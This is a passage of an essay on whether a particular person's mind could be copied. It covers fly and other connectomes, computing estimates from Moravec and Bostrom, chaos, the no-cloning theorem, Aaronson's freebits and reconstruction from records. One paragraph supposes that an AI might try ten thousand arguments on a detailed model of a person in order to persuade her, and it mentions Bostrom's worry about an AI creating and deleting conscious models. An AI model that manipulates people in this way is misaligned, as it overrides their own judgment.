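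The new maps of 2026 should make better tests possible, because they include the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. A map published in *Nature* in June showed that many local circuits control the fly's behaviour together, as The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* explains. A model of only the brain leaves out most of those circuits. In September, *Cell* published a complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with 166,700 neurons.

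The male map took ten years to make, and proofreading it took 44 person-years. 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026) reports that two days after the map's publication, a graduate student with help from GPT-6 Astra was using it to steer a fly around the video game Minecraft. Other hobbyists soon followed with their own projects. Mineault looked into these and found that most did not show a brain turning sensations into actions. For example, a fly that seemed to play the rhythm game Beat Saber had learned a single song and made little use of its vision.

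Researchers at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia presented a more careful model at a neuroscience conference in November. They linked each of the fly's 96 leg muscles to the neurons that control it, and linked thousands of bristles and other sensors to their neurons, according to 许 (2026), in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*. When they prompted the virtual fly to walk left or right, neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord showed activity like that of living flies. Activating those neurons while the virtual fly walked forward also made it turn. This test is much better evidence than a realistic video because it compares activity inside the model with activity inside a fly.

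### Zebrafish, mice and people

A zebrafish larva has about 100,000 neurons and a transparent head, so researchers can film most of its brain at work. The ZAPBench dataset contains a two-hour recording of more than 70,000 neurons in one fish as it responded to moving patterns, flashes and other sights. Several teams have trained AI models to predict the next part of the recording. The predictions are best over short periods, and adding data from two other fish to one model's training did not improve them.

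ZAPBench may be most valuable because researchers have also sliced and imaged the same fish's brain. In 2025, they expected its connectome within about a year. They could then check whether the brain's wiring predicts its activity, which is close to what a copy of Ruth would require. In an encouraging smaller study, a model of about 3,000 neurons in one fish's brainstem correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position, as measured in 20 other fish.

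In mice, the largest detailed map covers one cubic millimetre of the visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. It contains around 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and people have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. Projects now under way aim to map ten cubic millimetres. Researchers who model larger regions have to guess most of the wiring from statistics. The Blue Brain Project, which began in 2005, modelled 4.2 million rat neurons this way, less than a tenth of the rat brain.

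Eon nevertheless plans to emulate a whole mouse brain of 70 million neurons within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The emulation would not meet the minimum standard unless someone maps the other 99.8% of a mouse brain by then.

The human sample from Harvard and Google is one cubic millimetre, or about 0.00007% of a human brain. It contains about 16,000 neurons, and people had fully proofread 104 of them by the time of the 2025 survey. The human-scale model that ran on 14,000 processors did not reproduce any actual person's wiring.

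### Costs and missing data

Connectomes have become far cheaper per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm map cost $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, and that recent zebrafish projects cost about $100. Schons puts the cost for mice higher, at over $1,000 per neuron, because mouse neurons are larger and have more complicated branches. At that price, a mouse connectome would cost at least $70 billion and a human one at least $86 trillion, which is most of what the world economy produces in a year.

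Much of the cost is proofreading. In 2018, reconstructing a fly neuron took an average of 11.2 hours of human work. For the 2024 fly connectome, the average was 19 minutes. At that rate, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would take about 15 million person-years, so a human connectome is not feasible unless software does nearly all the checking. Newer tracing software has already cut some of the most important kinds of error by a factor of ten or more.

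Making connectomes cheaper would not solve the problem that has held back work on the worm. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that a lack of data limits brain models more severely than a lack of computing power. Very few datasets combine the wiring and the activity of the same animal, and even those usually lack the chemistry. Recording a brain's activity is often not enough either, because two neurons may fire together without one affecting the other. To find out whether one does, researchers have to stimulate or silence neurons and see what changes. In a fly, the connectome makes this more manageable by narrowing about 20 billion possible pairs of neurons to the 2 million or so, about 0.01%, that connect.

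Nobody can do this for a whole human brain. Dead tissue can be preserved for as long as a scan takes, but a living brain has to survive the measurements, and light does not reach far into it. Schons thinks that recording a whole mouse brain, neuron by neuron, may not be possible until late this century, if ever. So the survey recommends studying small animals to learn how a neuron's structure and chemistry determine its behaviour, then using those rules to fill in what scans of larger brains leave out.

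A copy of Ruth would require rules accurate enough to preserve what distinguishes her from other people. Researchers could test this inexpensively in flies, because even genetically identical flies have lasting individual habits, such as a tendency to turn left. They could record a fly's habits, map its brain and see whether a model of that brain turned the same way. Shiu's team had to test its model on other flies, because the fly that supplied the connectome was dead.

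## Whether greater intelligence would make copying a mind easy

Researchers lack the data to copy even a worm convincingly, but a superintelligence might find a way to get the data, or manage with less. The roboticist Hans Moravec made the strongest version of this claim in *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992). He predicted that powerful minds of the far future would sometimes think about people from the past in such detail that a remembered person would be "as alive there as anywhere". He thought that if these minds spent "only an infinitesimal fraction of their energy" on the human past, they would eventually replay our entire history many times.

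Moravec was blunter in a 1995 interview with Charles Platt for *Wired*. He said machines would re-create our whole civilisation, with everyone in it, "down to the atomic level", and that "it will cost them very little".

He qualified both statements. In the interview, he added that the machines would use data compression to remove whatever "isn't important", so the copies would not match every atom. In the essay, he acknowledged that some of the replays would be invented. An invented cellist could be complete in every detail without being a copy of Ruth or anyone else.

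The claim that brain emulation is possible is much weaker than Moravec's. Well-known arguments by Bostrom and Yudkowsky bear on parts of Moravec's claim. Bostrom's is about computing power, and Yudkowsky's is about how much a mind can infer from little data. Neither concludes that exact copying would be easy.

### What the argument leaves out

The case for Moravec's claim has four premises and a conclusion:

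1. A brain obeys the laws of physics.
2. A powerful enough computer can simulate anything that obeys those laws.
3. A superintelligence would have enough computing power.
4. It would also invent the instruments and methods that people lack.
5. It could therefore copy any human mind exactly, with little effort.

A simulation needs a starting state as well as laws. A complete theory of the brain would supply the laws, but not the state of Ruth's brain on the day of the copy. A meteorologist with perfect equations and unlimited computers still could not forecast Saturday's weather without knowing today's. So even if the premises about physics and computing are true, the conclusion depends on whether new instruments could read the state of a particular brain, and how much that would cost.

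### Enough computing for every mind in history

The premise about computing power has the best support. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, wanted to show that an advanced civilisation could afford to simulate its ancestors. He cites an estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform about 10⁴² operations a second, using only designs that engineers had already worked out on paper. He then estimates the computing needed for all human thought so far:

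100 billion people × 50 years × 30 million seconds a year × 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations a second.

Bostrom gives the total as 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. The numbers he multiplies come to 1.5 × 10³⁴ to 1.5 × 10³⁷, about fifteen times as much, but this hardly affects his argument. Even at the top of the corrected range, the planet-sized computer could rerun every thought anyone has ever had in 15 millionths of a second.

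The result is much more sensitive to the level of detail. Bostrom's lowest figure for one brain, 10¹⁴ operations a second, comes from a method that Moravec (1989) explains in *After Life* using the retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye. The retina sends about ten results a second along each of a million nerve fibres. Computer vision programs needed at least 100 instructions to produce one such result, so the retina does the work of about a billion instructions a second. Moravec multiplied this by 10,000 to get 10¹³ instructions a second for the whole brain, a tenth of Bostrom's figure.

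This method measures what a program needs in order to do the retina's job by any means available. It is a reasonable way to estimate the cost of a humanlike mind, but a copy of Ruth may have to follow her brain's own way of working, which could take far more computing. The estimates in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap fit that purpose better. With the corrected figure of 10¹⁹ for the simplest level, they give these results for the planet-sized computer:

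| What the model tracks | Operations per second for one brain | Brains it could run in real time | Time to rerun all human thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections and the firing of each neuron | 10¹⁹ | 10²³ | 0.0015 seconds |
| Also voltages and ion channels | 10²² | 10²⁰ | 1.5 seconds |
| Also small molecules | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁷ | 25 minutes |
| Also proteins, and where groups of them are | 10³⁰ | 10¹² | 5 years |
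| Every single molecule | 10⁴³ | 0.1 | 50 trillion years |

At the level of single molecules, a planet-sized computer would need ten seconds to simulate one second of one brain. At every other level in the table, it could run more than a hundred copies of everyone alive. A superintelligence would therefore probably have enough computing power to run functional copies, unless they need nearly molecular detail. It could well lack the computing power for the atom-by-atom copies in Moravec's interview.

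A better computer might change that. Bostrom also cites the physicist Seth Lloyd, who calculated that the laws of physics limit a one-kilogram computer to 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. A computer that reached a billionth of this speed per kilogram could simulate one brain molecule by molecule while weighing only about 20 kilograms. But nobody knows how to build such a machine, whereas the planet-sized computer relies on known principles.

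Bostrom's simulations need less computing power partly because they use shortcuts that an exact copy would rule out. The computer would fill in microscopic detail only when someone looked through a microscope. If a simulated person noticed a mistake, whoever was running the simulation could edit that person's brain state, or go back a few seconds and try again. These shortcuts would make a simulated world convincing to its inhabitants, but a copy whose brain state had been edited would no longer match the original person.

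### How much a mind could infer from little data

A superintelligence would need fewer measurements if it could learn more from each one. *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008) makes this point with a story set in a world where the average IQ is 140. The stars begin to brighten or dim, one each second, and the changes encode a message of 4,194,304 bits. A second message arrives ten years later. Scientists gradually work out that the messages are pictures of a world with five dimensions of space and discover many of its laws of motion.

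The senders are slow and not very bright. The humans study their psychology, talk their way onto the senders' version of the internet and persuade one of them to mix some chemicals, which assemble themselves into tiny machines. From their first conversation to the end of the story, three days pass for the senders and half a billion years for the humans.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in what he saw. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, though it might still consider Newton's theory more likely.

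The blogger titotal disputed this passage in a long reply in 2023. Newton's theory explains a falling apple with much simpler mathematics than general relativity, and three frames of video would not reveal the tiny effects that distinguish the two theories. Yudkowsky allows for this, since he claims only that the superintelligence would be considering general relativity. But considering a theory does not establish that it is true, and copying Ruth would require accurate knowledge of her brain.

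The claim about the apple has little experimental support. In the LessWrong discussion *minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, someone cited as evidence a program that had rediscovered laws of physics from raw measurements. Silas Barta objected that the program's designers had told it to look for quantities that stay constant, and had picked the situation because that advice would work there. Yudkowsky agreed and called the result "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo".

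Yudkowsky is right, though, that people are far from the limits of inference. A mind much better at it could probably learn a great deal about brains in general from data that neuroscientists already have. But the limits he describes would still be a problem for copying a particular brain. On average, each bit of data can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are, and a bit that has no correlation with a quantity can't be used to infer it.

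### Facts that exist only in one brain

The message in Yudkowsky's story contains about half a megabyte. A map of all the connections in Ruth's brain, with their strengths, would take up about 500 terabytes, a billion times as much. Much of that map may be predictable, since human brains have a lot in common. But if even a thousandth of it were unique to Ruth and impossible to guess, a half-megabyte message could supply at most a millionth of what was missing, however intelligent its reader was.

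The laws of physics are much easier to infer than the details of Ruth's mind. They are short enough to write on a page and the same everywhere, so any falling apple provides evidence about gravity. The strengths of Ruth's synapses depend on her genes, on chance events while her brain was growing and on everything that has happened to her since. The laws of physics are consistent with billions of other people, so even a superintelligence could not work out from them what Ruth remembers, such as how her grandmother's kitchen smelled.

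A superintelligence that generated every possible brain would still have to measure Ruth's. One of the brains would be hers, but only someone who already had the information in her brain could pick it out. *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence* (Moravec, 1998) describes a similar problem with a library that contains every possible book in alphabetical order. To find a book, the reader has to choose its first letter, then its second, and so on, which takes as much effort as writing it.

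No one could build the library either. If the planet-sized computer tried one combination of synapse strengths per operation for as long as the universe has existed, it would get through about 4 × 10⁵⁹ combinations. With 16 possible strengths per synapse, that is enough to try every setting of 49 of Ruth's roughly 100 trillion synapses.

Designing a humanlike mind requires far less information than copying a particular one. Moravec estimated in *After Life* that human DNA contains about a billion well-chosen bits. That is about one four-millionth of the information in the map of Ruth's connections, but with a womb and an upbringing it is enough to produce a person. A superintelligence that understood how brains develop could perhaps simulate the growth of a typical brain and give it a childhood. The result might learn the cello and tap the table before disagreeing, but it would still be a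 new person with none of Ruth's memories, as her identical twin would be.

*After Life* is best known for an imaginary operation that depends on both kinds of knowledge. A robot surgeon opens an awake patient's skull and measures the top layer of the brain. It combines these measurements with "a comprehensive understanding of human neural architecture" to write a program that imitates the layer, then adjusts the program until its signals almost match the layer's. The patient can press a button to switch between the tissue and the program, and should feel no difference. The surgeon then removes the tissue and moves to the next layer. Superhuman intelligence could supply the understanding of neural architecture before the patient arrived, but the surgeon would still have to measure every layer of that patient's brain.

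General knowledge can reduce the amount of measurement needed, as it did when Shiu's team inferred which connections in its fly model were excitatory and which were inhibitory. A superintelligence could infer much more, and might fill in damaged parts of a scan from their surroundings or deduce a synapse's strength from its shape. How much it could infer depends on how much of a brain's structure is predictable from the rest, which nobody has measured in humans. Recordings, letters and friends' memories also contain some information about Ruth, although most are indirect evidence about her brain.

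### What would still take time

A superintelligence that wanted to copy Ruth would have to wait for some physical work, because thinking faster doesn't make tissue grow faster. The humans in *That Alien Message* had millions of years to plan, but they still had to wait for one of the senders to mix the chemicals before they could act at their own speed.

Some of that work would be experiments to find out which details of a brain matter. Neurons grown from stem cells take one to three months to mature. The synaptic changes that store lasting memories develop over hours, days or weeks, so an experiment that follows them from beginning to end takes that long, however many experiments the AI runs at once. Accurate simulations of molecules might replace many experiments, but someone would first have to check the simulations against real tissue.

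The scan would need an enormous amount of equipment. With LICONN, a recent form of expansion microscopy, an ordinary laboratory microscope takes about 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre at the resolution needed to trace connections. At that rate, one microscope would need about 890,000 years to image a human brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres. Some microscopes already collect image points 56 times as fast, though not yet at a high enough resolution. If a superintelligence found a way to reach that resolution at the same speed, about 16,000 microscopes could finish the scan in a year, but somebody would still have to build them and prepare the tissue.

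The scan would destroy Ruth's brain, so the AI could not scan it again if the first scan missed an important protein. A careful AI would therefore practise on mice first, compare each copy with recordings of the living animal, and perhaps repeat the process with monkeys.

These delays add up to months or years. That is far less time than human researchers are likely to need, but most people would not call it easy. The estimate could be too long, because it assumes that the AI would use improved versions of present instruments, and the AI might instead invent a method that nobody has thought of. Yudkowsky writes that he doesn't trust his own ability to set limits on what a superintelligence could do. His caution is sensible as long as the proposed method does not conflict with physics.

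Copying Ruth's mind would be easiest once a first copy exists. Moravec points out that a mind in the form of a program can be copied to other machines like any other program. Another copy of Ruth would require only the computing needed to run it. But copying her brother would require another scan, and its price would depend on the equipment and labour, even if the AI had worked out the method long before.

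### Minds created inside predictions

A superintelligence might create human minds without trying to copy anyone. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom worried that an AI might predict people's behaviour by running very detailed models of them. If a model were detailed enough to be conscious, the AI would have created a person, and might commit what Bostrom called "mind crime" by making that person suffer or deleting them once it had its answer.

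*That Alien Message* mentions the extreme case of Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every hypothesis a computer could run and gives more weight to simpler ones. Some of those hypotheses are whole universes with people in them. Yudkowsky notes that anyone who carried out the method literally would create infinitely many conscious beings "trapped inside the computations", and he is glad that it is only a formalism. No real AI could use the method, because it would need infinite computing power, but a real AI could still include a detailed model of a person in one of its hypotheses.

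But useful predictions rarely need so much detail. An insurance company can predict how many of its customers will crash their cars next year without modelling anyone's brain. Moravec expected household robots to anticipate people's reactions by "roughly modeling" their mental states, much as people do with one another. If an AI wanted to know whether Ruth would agree to play at a wedding in June, it could learn most of what it needed from her diary and her usual fee.

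Adding more detail also helps less and less. An AI could run a functional copy of Ruth many times to learn how often she chooses tea over coffee, but a record of her past orders might be nearly as accurate and would take almost no computation.

The reply is convincing for most everyday predictions, but an AI that wanted to persuade Ruth of something she would normally reject might gain a lot by trying ten thousand arguments on a detailed model of her. A rough model might not match her reaction to an unfamiliar argument. Bostrom's paper on simulation raises a related doubt about "shadow-people", who are simulated only well enough that the fully simulated people around them notice nothing odd. He points out that it isn't clear how much less computing power they would need, or whether anything could behave just like a human being without being conscious.

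Abundant computing power makes the exceptions more important. If only one prediction in a million involved a conscious model, an AI that made a trillion predictions would create a million minds. It would not need accurate data about anyone to do this, because a model of Ruth with the wrong memories could be just as conscious as an accurate one. Creating a mind by accident might therefore be much easier for an AI than copying a particular person on purpose.

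## Physical limits on an exact copy

Most obstacles to copying a particular person are practical, and a superintelligence might overcome them with better instruments. As the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), anyone can answer a practical objection by imagining more advanced technology, such as tiny robots that scan a brain from the inside. Only the laws of physics or logic could make copying impossible regardless of the technology.

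### Why a copy would soon diverge

In a chaotic system, a tiny error in the starting state grows exponentially. If an error begins at size ε₀ and multiplies by e (about 2.72) in every interval τ, its size after time t is

ε(t) = ε₀ × e^(t/τ).

Suppose a scan measures a signal in Ruth's brain to within one part in a billion, and errors multiply by e every 50 milliseconds. The error is then as large as the signal after 50 × ln(10⁹) milliseconds, or about one second. After that, the copy's signal tells us nothing about Ruth's. More precise measurement delays this only slightly:

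| Starting error | Time until the error is as large as the signal |
|---|---|
| one part in a million | 0.7 seconds |
| one part in a billion | 1.0 seconds |
| one part in a trillion | 1.4 seconds |
| one part in 10⁸⁷ | 10 seconds |

The 50-millisecond figure is only an illustration. Aaronson leaves open whether a microscopic change takes seconds, hours or days to alter what a brain does. But as long as errors grow exponentially, the copier must multiply the precision again for each extra stretch of accurate prediction.

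Noise would make Ruth and her copy diverge even if the scan were perfect. The standard equations for how a neuron fires treat the opening and closing of its sodium channels as random. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, whom Aaronson quotes, says nobody knows how much of this randomness comes from quantum effects and how much from the ordinary motion of molecules. According to *Experimental motivation and empirical consistency in minimal no-collapse quantum mechanics*, the activity of the brain's roughly 10¹⁴ synapses causes far more everyday unpredictability than pure quantum uncertainty does.

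Chaos and noise rule out predicting a person's exact future, but they don't rule out a functional copy, which only has to match the range and odds of the person's behaviour. Suppose Ruth chooses tea on 70% of mornings and coffee on the rest, and so does her copy. If their choices are independent, they will choose different drinks on 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of mornings. Two reruns of Ruth's own morning would differ just as often, so these differences don't show that the copy is inaccurate. The copy needs a source of random numbers with the right probabilities, but it doesn't need to reproduce each random event in her brain.

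Aaronson makes the same distinction for the weather. A supercomputer with the best possible measurements might calculate a 23% chance of a thunderstorm in Shanghai on a certain day next year. Adding one butterfly could change whether the storm happens, but it would hardly change the 23%. He suspects brains are more delicate. If a neuron is on the verge of firing, a tiny change might alter the odds of a decision, and one very bad decision can affect the rest of a person's life. After a few years, Ruth and her copy might therefore be leading quite different lives, although Ruth could have led either one.

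### States that nobody can copy

Quantum theory limits what a copier can find out about the starting state itself. The simplest quantum system, a qubit, can be in a superposition, a combination of two states that physicists write as

α|0⟩ + β|1⟩.

Measuring a qubit in the state α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|². The measurement also destroys any further information the qubit held about α and β, so nobody can determine an unknown state from a single qubit.

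The no-cloning theorem says that no procedure can take a system in an unknown quantum state and produce two systems in that state. The proof is short. Suppose a machine turns |0⟩ into |00⟩ and |1⟩ into |11⟩, so it copies both of these states correctly. Quantum systems evolve linearly, which means that the machine must treat each part of a superposition separately. Given the qubit above, it produces

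α|00⟩ + β|11⟩.

But two true copies of the qubit would be

α²|00⟩ + αβ|01⟩ + αβ|10⟩ + β²|11⟩.

The two results agree only if α or β is zero, in which case there was no superposition to copy.

The theorem does not apply to someone who already knows how to prepare the state, because that person can prepare it again. But nobody knows how to prepare the quantum state of Ruth's brain, so no copier, however intelligent, could reliably make a strict physical duplicate of her while leaving the original unchanged. Physicists can transfer an unknown quantum state to another place by quantum teleportation, which uses ordinary signals and pairs of specially linked particles, but the sender's measurement destroys the original state. In principle, teleportation could replace Ruth with a perfect physical duplicate, but it could not produce a duplicate that exists alongside her.

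This would not prevent a functional copy if thought and behaviour depend only on larger features of the brain, such as the strengths of its synapses. The physicist Niels Bohr suspected that living things might be harder to study than this would suggest. In a 1932 lecture, he said that anyone who tried to trace the part played by every atom in an animal would surely kill it. Alan Turing mentioned a similar worry in a 1951 radio talk, in which he otherwise defended the idea that a digital computer could behave like a brain.

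Aaronson developed this worry into a specific proposal, in which an electron in the brain absorbs a single photon. This shifts a few molecules near a sodium channel, the channel opens, and a neuron fires that otherwise would not have. Other neurons respond, and the person makes a different decision. If the decision depended on the photon's quantum state, a copier could not learn that state without the risk of changing it.

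Physicists can calculate the odds that a radioactive atom will decay in the next hour, and a copy could imitate the decay with random numbers. Ordinary quantum randomness would therefore not be enough for Aaronson's purpose, so he supposes that some qubits are "freebits", for which no measurement of anything in the universe could establish even the odds. The uncertainty about them would have to go back to the state of the universe at the Big Bang. If freebits affected Ruth's decisions, a copier could not work out exact probabilities for everything she might do.

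Aaronson is sceptical of this picture. He argues only that it fits known physics and that evidence could refute it. It would fail if microscopic events took a year to influence a decision, but not if they took ten seconds. It would also fail if every relevant photon came from a source that a predictor could measure instead. For example, a predictor could inspect a laser and calculate the state of its light. The sun, which emits most of the photons that reach the Earth, raises much the same problem.

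Radiation left over from the early universe is a better candidate, because many of its photons have travelled undisturbed since about 380,000 years after the Big Bang. But a deep mine would shield a person from it, and it would be strange if going underground made someone's decisions easier to predict. Aaronson accepts that this radiation cannot be the whole explanation, but he has not abandoned the general idea. His later blog post *My podcast with Dan Faggella* suggests that the "unclonability, unpredictability, and unrewindability of our minds" might be what is special about people.

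### What a copy without freebits would lack

Aaronson considers a thought experiment about a gerbil the most serious objection specific to freebits. In it, an AI program that can pass for human in conversation breaks ties between equally good options using the movements of a gerbil in a box. The gerbil makes the AI unpredictable but adds nothing to its intelligence, and an engineer could replace it with an ordinary random-number generator without changing the program. Freebits may likewise make a brain unpredictable without adding to its intelligence.

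Aaronson replies that nobody knows whether a brain's unpredictable part can be separated so cleanly from the rest. Someone copying a brain might record the connections between neurons, then find that smaller features also matter, and then even smaller ones, until they reached features they could not measure without changing them. But he acknowledges that the smallest features relevant to thought may be many orders of magnitude larger than those the no-cloning theorem protects. In that case, a scanner could record everything relevant to thought without reaching the quantum limit.

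Memory is one reason to expect such a gap. Ruth has recalled her grandmother's kitchen hundreds of times, so her brain must store the memory in a form that survives repeated use. An unknown quantum state doesn't, because reading it generally changes it. In Aaronson's picture, a freebit is used up once it has influenced a large-scale event. So freebits might affect what Ruth does next, but they are poorly suited to storing her memories or character.

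A copy without freebits could still meet the functional standard. Suppose the most complete description of Ruth that physics allowed gave her between a 10% and a 30% chance of accepting a new job. A copy with a 20% chance would fit that description. It might turn down a job that Ruth accepted, but Ruth might also turn it down if the day were rerun. The freebit proposal would be an obstacle to a functional copy only if the states that nobody can copy also stored lasting information about her, and there is no evidence that they do.

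A copy that only had to behave like the person would be even easier to make. Aaronson thinks that even if freebits exist, harmless measurements might provide enough information for a digital "mockup" that could fool a person's closest friends and relatives, possibly for decades.

### How long quantum states last in a brain

Some theories give quantum states a much larger role in thought. The physicist Roger Penrose has suggested that the brain works partly as a quantum computer, which would need superpositions to last long enough to be used in a calculation. Superpositions are fragile because anything that interacts with one can carry away information about it and so destroy it, a process physicists call decoherence.

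Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, estimated how quickly decoherence happens in neurons. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions (charged atoms) move from outside the cell to inside. A neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing would have those ions on both sides of its membrane at once. One collision with a water molecule or another ion is enough to reveal which side an ion is on. For one ion, this takes about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. With a million ions, the first collision comes about a million times sooner, so the superposition lasts about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. A neuron takes about a thousandth of a second to fire, which is about 10¹⁷ times as long.

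Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff looked instead for quantum effects in microtubules, hollow protein tubes that help cells keep their shape. Tegmark estimated that a superposition in a microtubule would last 10⁻¹³ seconds. *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, a reply to Tegmark, accepts that superpositions of firing neurons are unlikely, but argues that his microtubule calculation describes a different model from the one Penrose and Hameroff proposed. The dispute leaves some doubt about Tegmark's exact figure, but the figure would have to be too small by a factor of a trillion for a superposition to last through a tenth of a second of thought. *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology* (2007), a review by sceptical physicists, also concludes that decoherence makes large-scale quantum states in the brain very implausible.

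These estimates are strong evidence that a copier would not have to preserve long-lasting superpositions in Ruth's neurons. They are weaker evidence against freebits, because Aaronson accepts that superpositions cannot last in a warm, wet brain and requires only that a quantum state reach the brain and affect the outcome of a single event.

### Whether brains do something computers cannot

Penrose's interest in quantum physics came from an argument about mathematics, which the philosopher John Lucas had put forward in 1961. It uses a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel. Imagine a machine, M, that judges whether mathematical statements are true. It never makes a mistake, but it may answer "I don't know". Gödel's methods make it possible to write a mathematical statement that amounts to:

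M will never affirm this statement.

If M affirmed the statement, the statement would be false and M would have made a mistake. Since M never makes mistakes, it will never affirm the statement, which is therefore true. Because we can see that the statement is true even though M will never affirm it, Lucas and Penrose conclude that human minds can do something that no such machine can, whatever its program. If they are right, no ordinary computer could run a fully accurate copy of Ruth's mind.

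One common reply to Penrose's argument is that it compares people with a machine that never makes mistakes, although every human mathematician makes them. Another is that we can be sure the statement is true only if we know that M is infallible, and it is hard to see how anyone could know that about a complicated machine. The argument also works against people. Penrose could not consistently affirm the statement "Penrose will never affirm this statement", but other people could, and so could a computer. That is a blind spot about one sentence, and it would be odd to conclude from it that a computer's mind is superior to his. In an interview with the Brain Preservation Foundation, Aaronson said that he, like most mathematicians and computer scientists, disagrees with Penrose's argument.

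Penrose's argument also requires a physical process that no computer can simulate, even with unlimited time. He hopes that a future theory of quantum gravity will include one. Aaronson considers this a weak point because, given a starting state, a computer can simulate every law of motion that physicists have discovered so far. Penrose's best evidence is a theorem that no program can always tell whether two four-dimensional shapes are equivalent, along with speculation that such shapes matter in quantum gravity.

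Chalmers points out that even if Penrose is right about the brain, engineers could build artificial systems that use the same quantum processes. Penrose's argument would then rule out a copy on an ordinary computer, but not on every kind of machine. This reply works well for building some humanlike mind, but it is less complete for copying a particular person, because the machine would also need the right starting state. If that included an unknown quantum state in Ruth's brain, the no-cloning theorem would prevent the machine from having it while she kept it.

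### Predicting a world from the inside

Some limits on prediction would hold even in a world without chaos or quantum effects. Suppose a forecaster tells Ruth at breakfast whether she will drink tea or coffee at lunch, and Ruth is determined to order the other one. The announced prediction will be wrong even if the forecaster knows the position of every atom in her brain.

The forecaster can avoid this problem by sealing the prediction in an envelope for Ruth to open after lunch. An announced prediction can also be right if Ruth usually does what people expect of her and the forecaster takes that into account. Engineers solve similar problems when they design control systems that adapt to the effects of their own actions. The physicist David Wolpert uses this example to criticize earlier writers who claimed that a prediction can never account for its own effect on the person who hears it.

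In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) proved a more general result, which doesn't depend on anyone being contrary. For any predictor that is part of the world it predicts, there is some question it cannot be sure of answering correctly, because its own answer is one of the facts about that world. One example is "Will your answer to this question be no?", where the predictor must answer yes or no. Yes would be wrong because its answer was not no, and no would be wrong because its answer was no.

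More computing power does not help. Adding more predictors and a supervisor to choose between them does not help either, because the result applies to the whole group as a single predictor. A separate machine could still predict the first one's answer, but *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) also shows that two independent predictors cannot both be certain to predict each other correctly. Suppose Ruth and her copy each secretly choose heads or tails. The copy wins if the choices match, and Ruth wins if they differ. If each could always foresee the other's choice, both would win every round, which is impossible.

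These results show that a superintelligence can't predict everything about a world that contains it, but they give little reason to think it couldn't predict Ruth, who is not part of it. Aaronson notes that one agent can predict another with only slightly more computing power than the other uses, if it has the necessary information. A copy doesn't have to predict Ruth, so it could run at the same speed as her brain, or more slowly, and still be accurate.

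### Whether every particle matters

The no-cloning theorem is the only one of these limits that rules out a whole kind of copy, the strict physical duplicate. The main reply is that we don't need such a copy, because people survive constant molecular change. Between breakfast and lunch, vast numbers of ions cross the membranes of Ruth's neurons, and her cells break down some proteins and build new ones. She still remembers the kitchen and can still play the cello. If having the same mind required every particle to be in the same state, she would lose hers in a tiny fraction of a second. We therefore can't reasonably require a copy to match Ruth more closely than she matches herself from one moment to the next, though whether the copy would be the same person is a further question.

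The reply is convincing, but it does not show how large a copier's errors could safely be. Ruth's body largely preserves the pattern of its molecules as it replaces worn-out ones, whereas a copier has to work out the pattern. Aaronson expects that many molecular changes would not affect which neurons fire, but that a few would have a large effect by pushing an important neuron over its firing threshold.

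A brain's tolerance of random change is also weak evidence that it would tolerate errors that all go in the same direction. In a neuron that adds up 10,000 equal inputs, random copying errors of about 10% in the strength of each input mostly cancel out, so the total is wrong by only about 0.1%. If the copier instead makes every input 10% too strong, the total is 10% too high, and the neuron may fire when it should stay silent. A small but consistent mistake could therefore make a copy fail, even though Ruth's own brain copes with far more molecular disorder. But unlike a quantum state that nobody can measure without changing it, a consistent mistake is one that a careful copier could find and correct by comparing the copy's activity with recordings of Ruth's.

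## Rebuilding a person from records instead of a brain

If Ruth dies and nobody preserves her brain, a superintelligence trying to copy her would have to work from whatever records remain. Chalmers (2014) calls this "reconstructive uploading" in *Mind Uploading*. The records could include brain scans and other medical data, DNA, recordings, her writings and other people's memories of her.

Chalmers thinks it is "not out of the question" that a superintelligent AI could get a long way toward reconstructing a person from limited records, because the general structure of human beings rules out many possible reconstructions. With extensive video and detailed brain images, it might in principle build something close to a functional isomorph, a system whose parts interact just as the parts of the original brain did. But he doesn't say how detailed the images must be. If they showed every connection,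 reconstruction would be much like ordinary uploading after a delay. It is much harder for someone who left only words, pictures and DNA.

Chalmers also doubts that our successors will want to rebuild everyone who ever lived. His own strategy is to write about uploading in the hope that someone will reconstruct him "if only to prove me wrong".

### Different people who leave the same records

The main problem with reconstruction is that different minds can produce the same records. Suppose that Ruth and another cellist, Miriam, receive the same five requests to play, and that only their replies to the first four survive:

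| Request | Ruth | Miriam |
|---|---|---|
| A pupil's wedding in town | yes | yes |
| A neighbour's funeral | yes | yes |
| A stranger's party 200 miles away | no | no |
| A festival abroad, run by strangers | no | no |
| An old friend's wedding 300 miles away (reply lost) | yes | no |

Ruth plays for people she knows, while Miriam plays wherever she can get home the same evening. In the first four requests, everyone they knew lived nearby and every stranger was far away, so both rules gave the same answers. An AI can't work out from those answers which rule produced them, however intelligent it is.

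The variety of the records can matter more than their quantity. One reply to a distant friend would help, even if a thousand more replies to friends who lived nearby would not. An AI can ask Ruth the question that distinguishes the two rules while she is alive, but after her death it has to rely on her answers to whatever people happened to ask.

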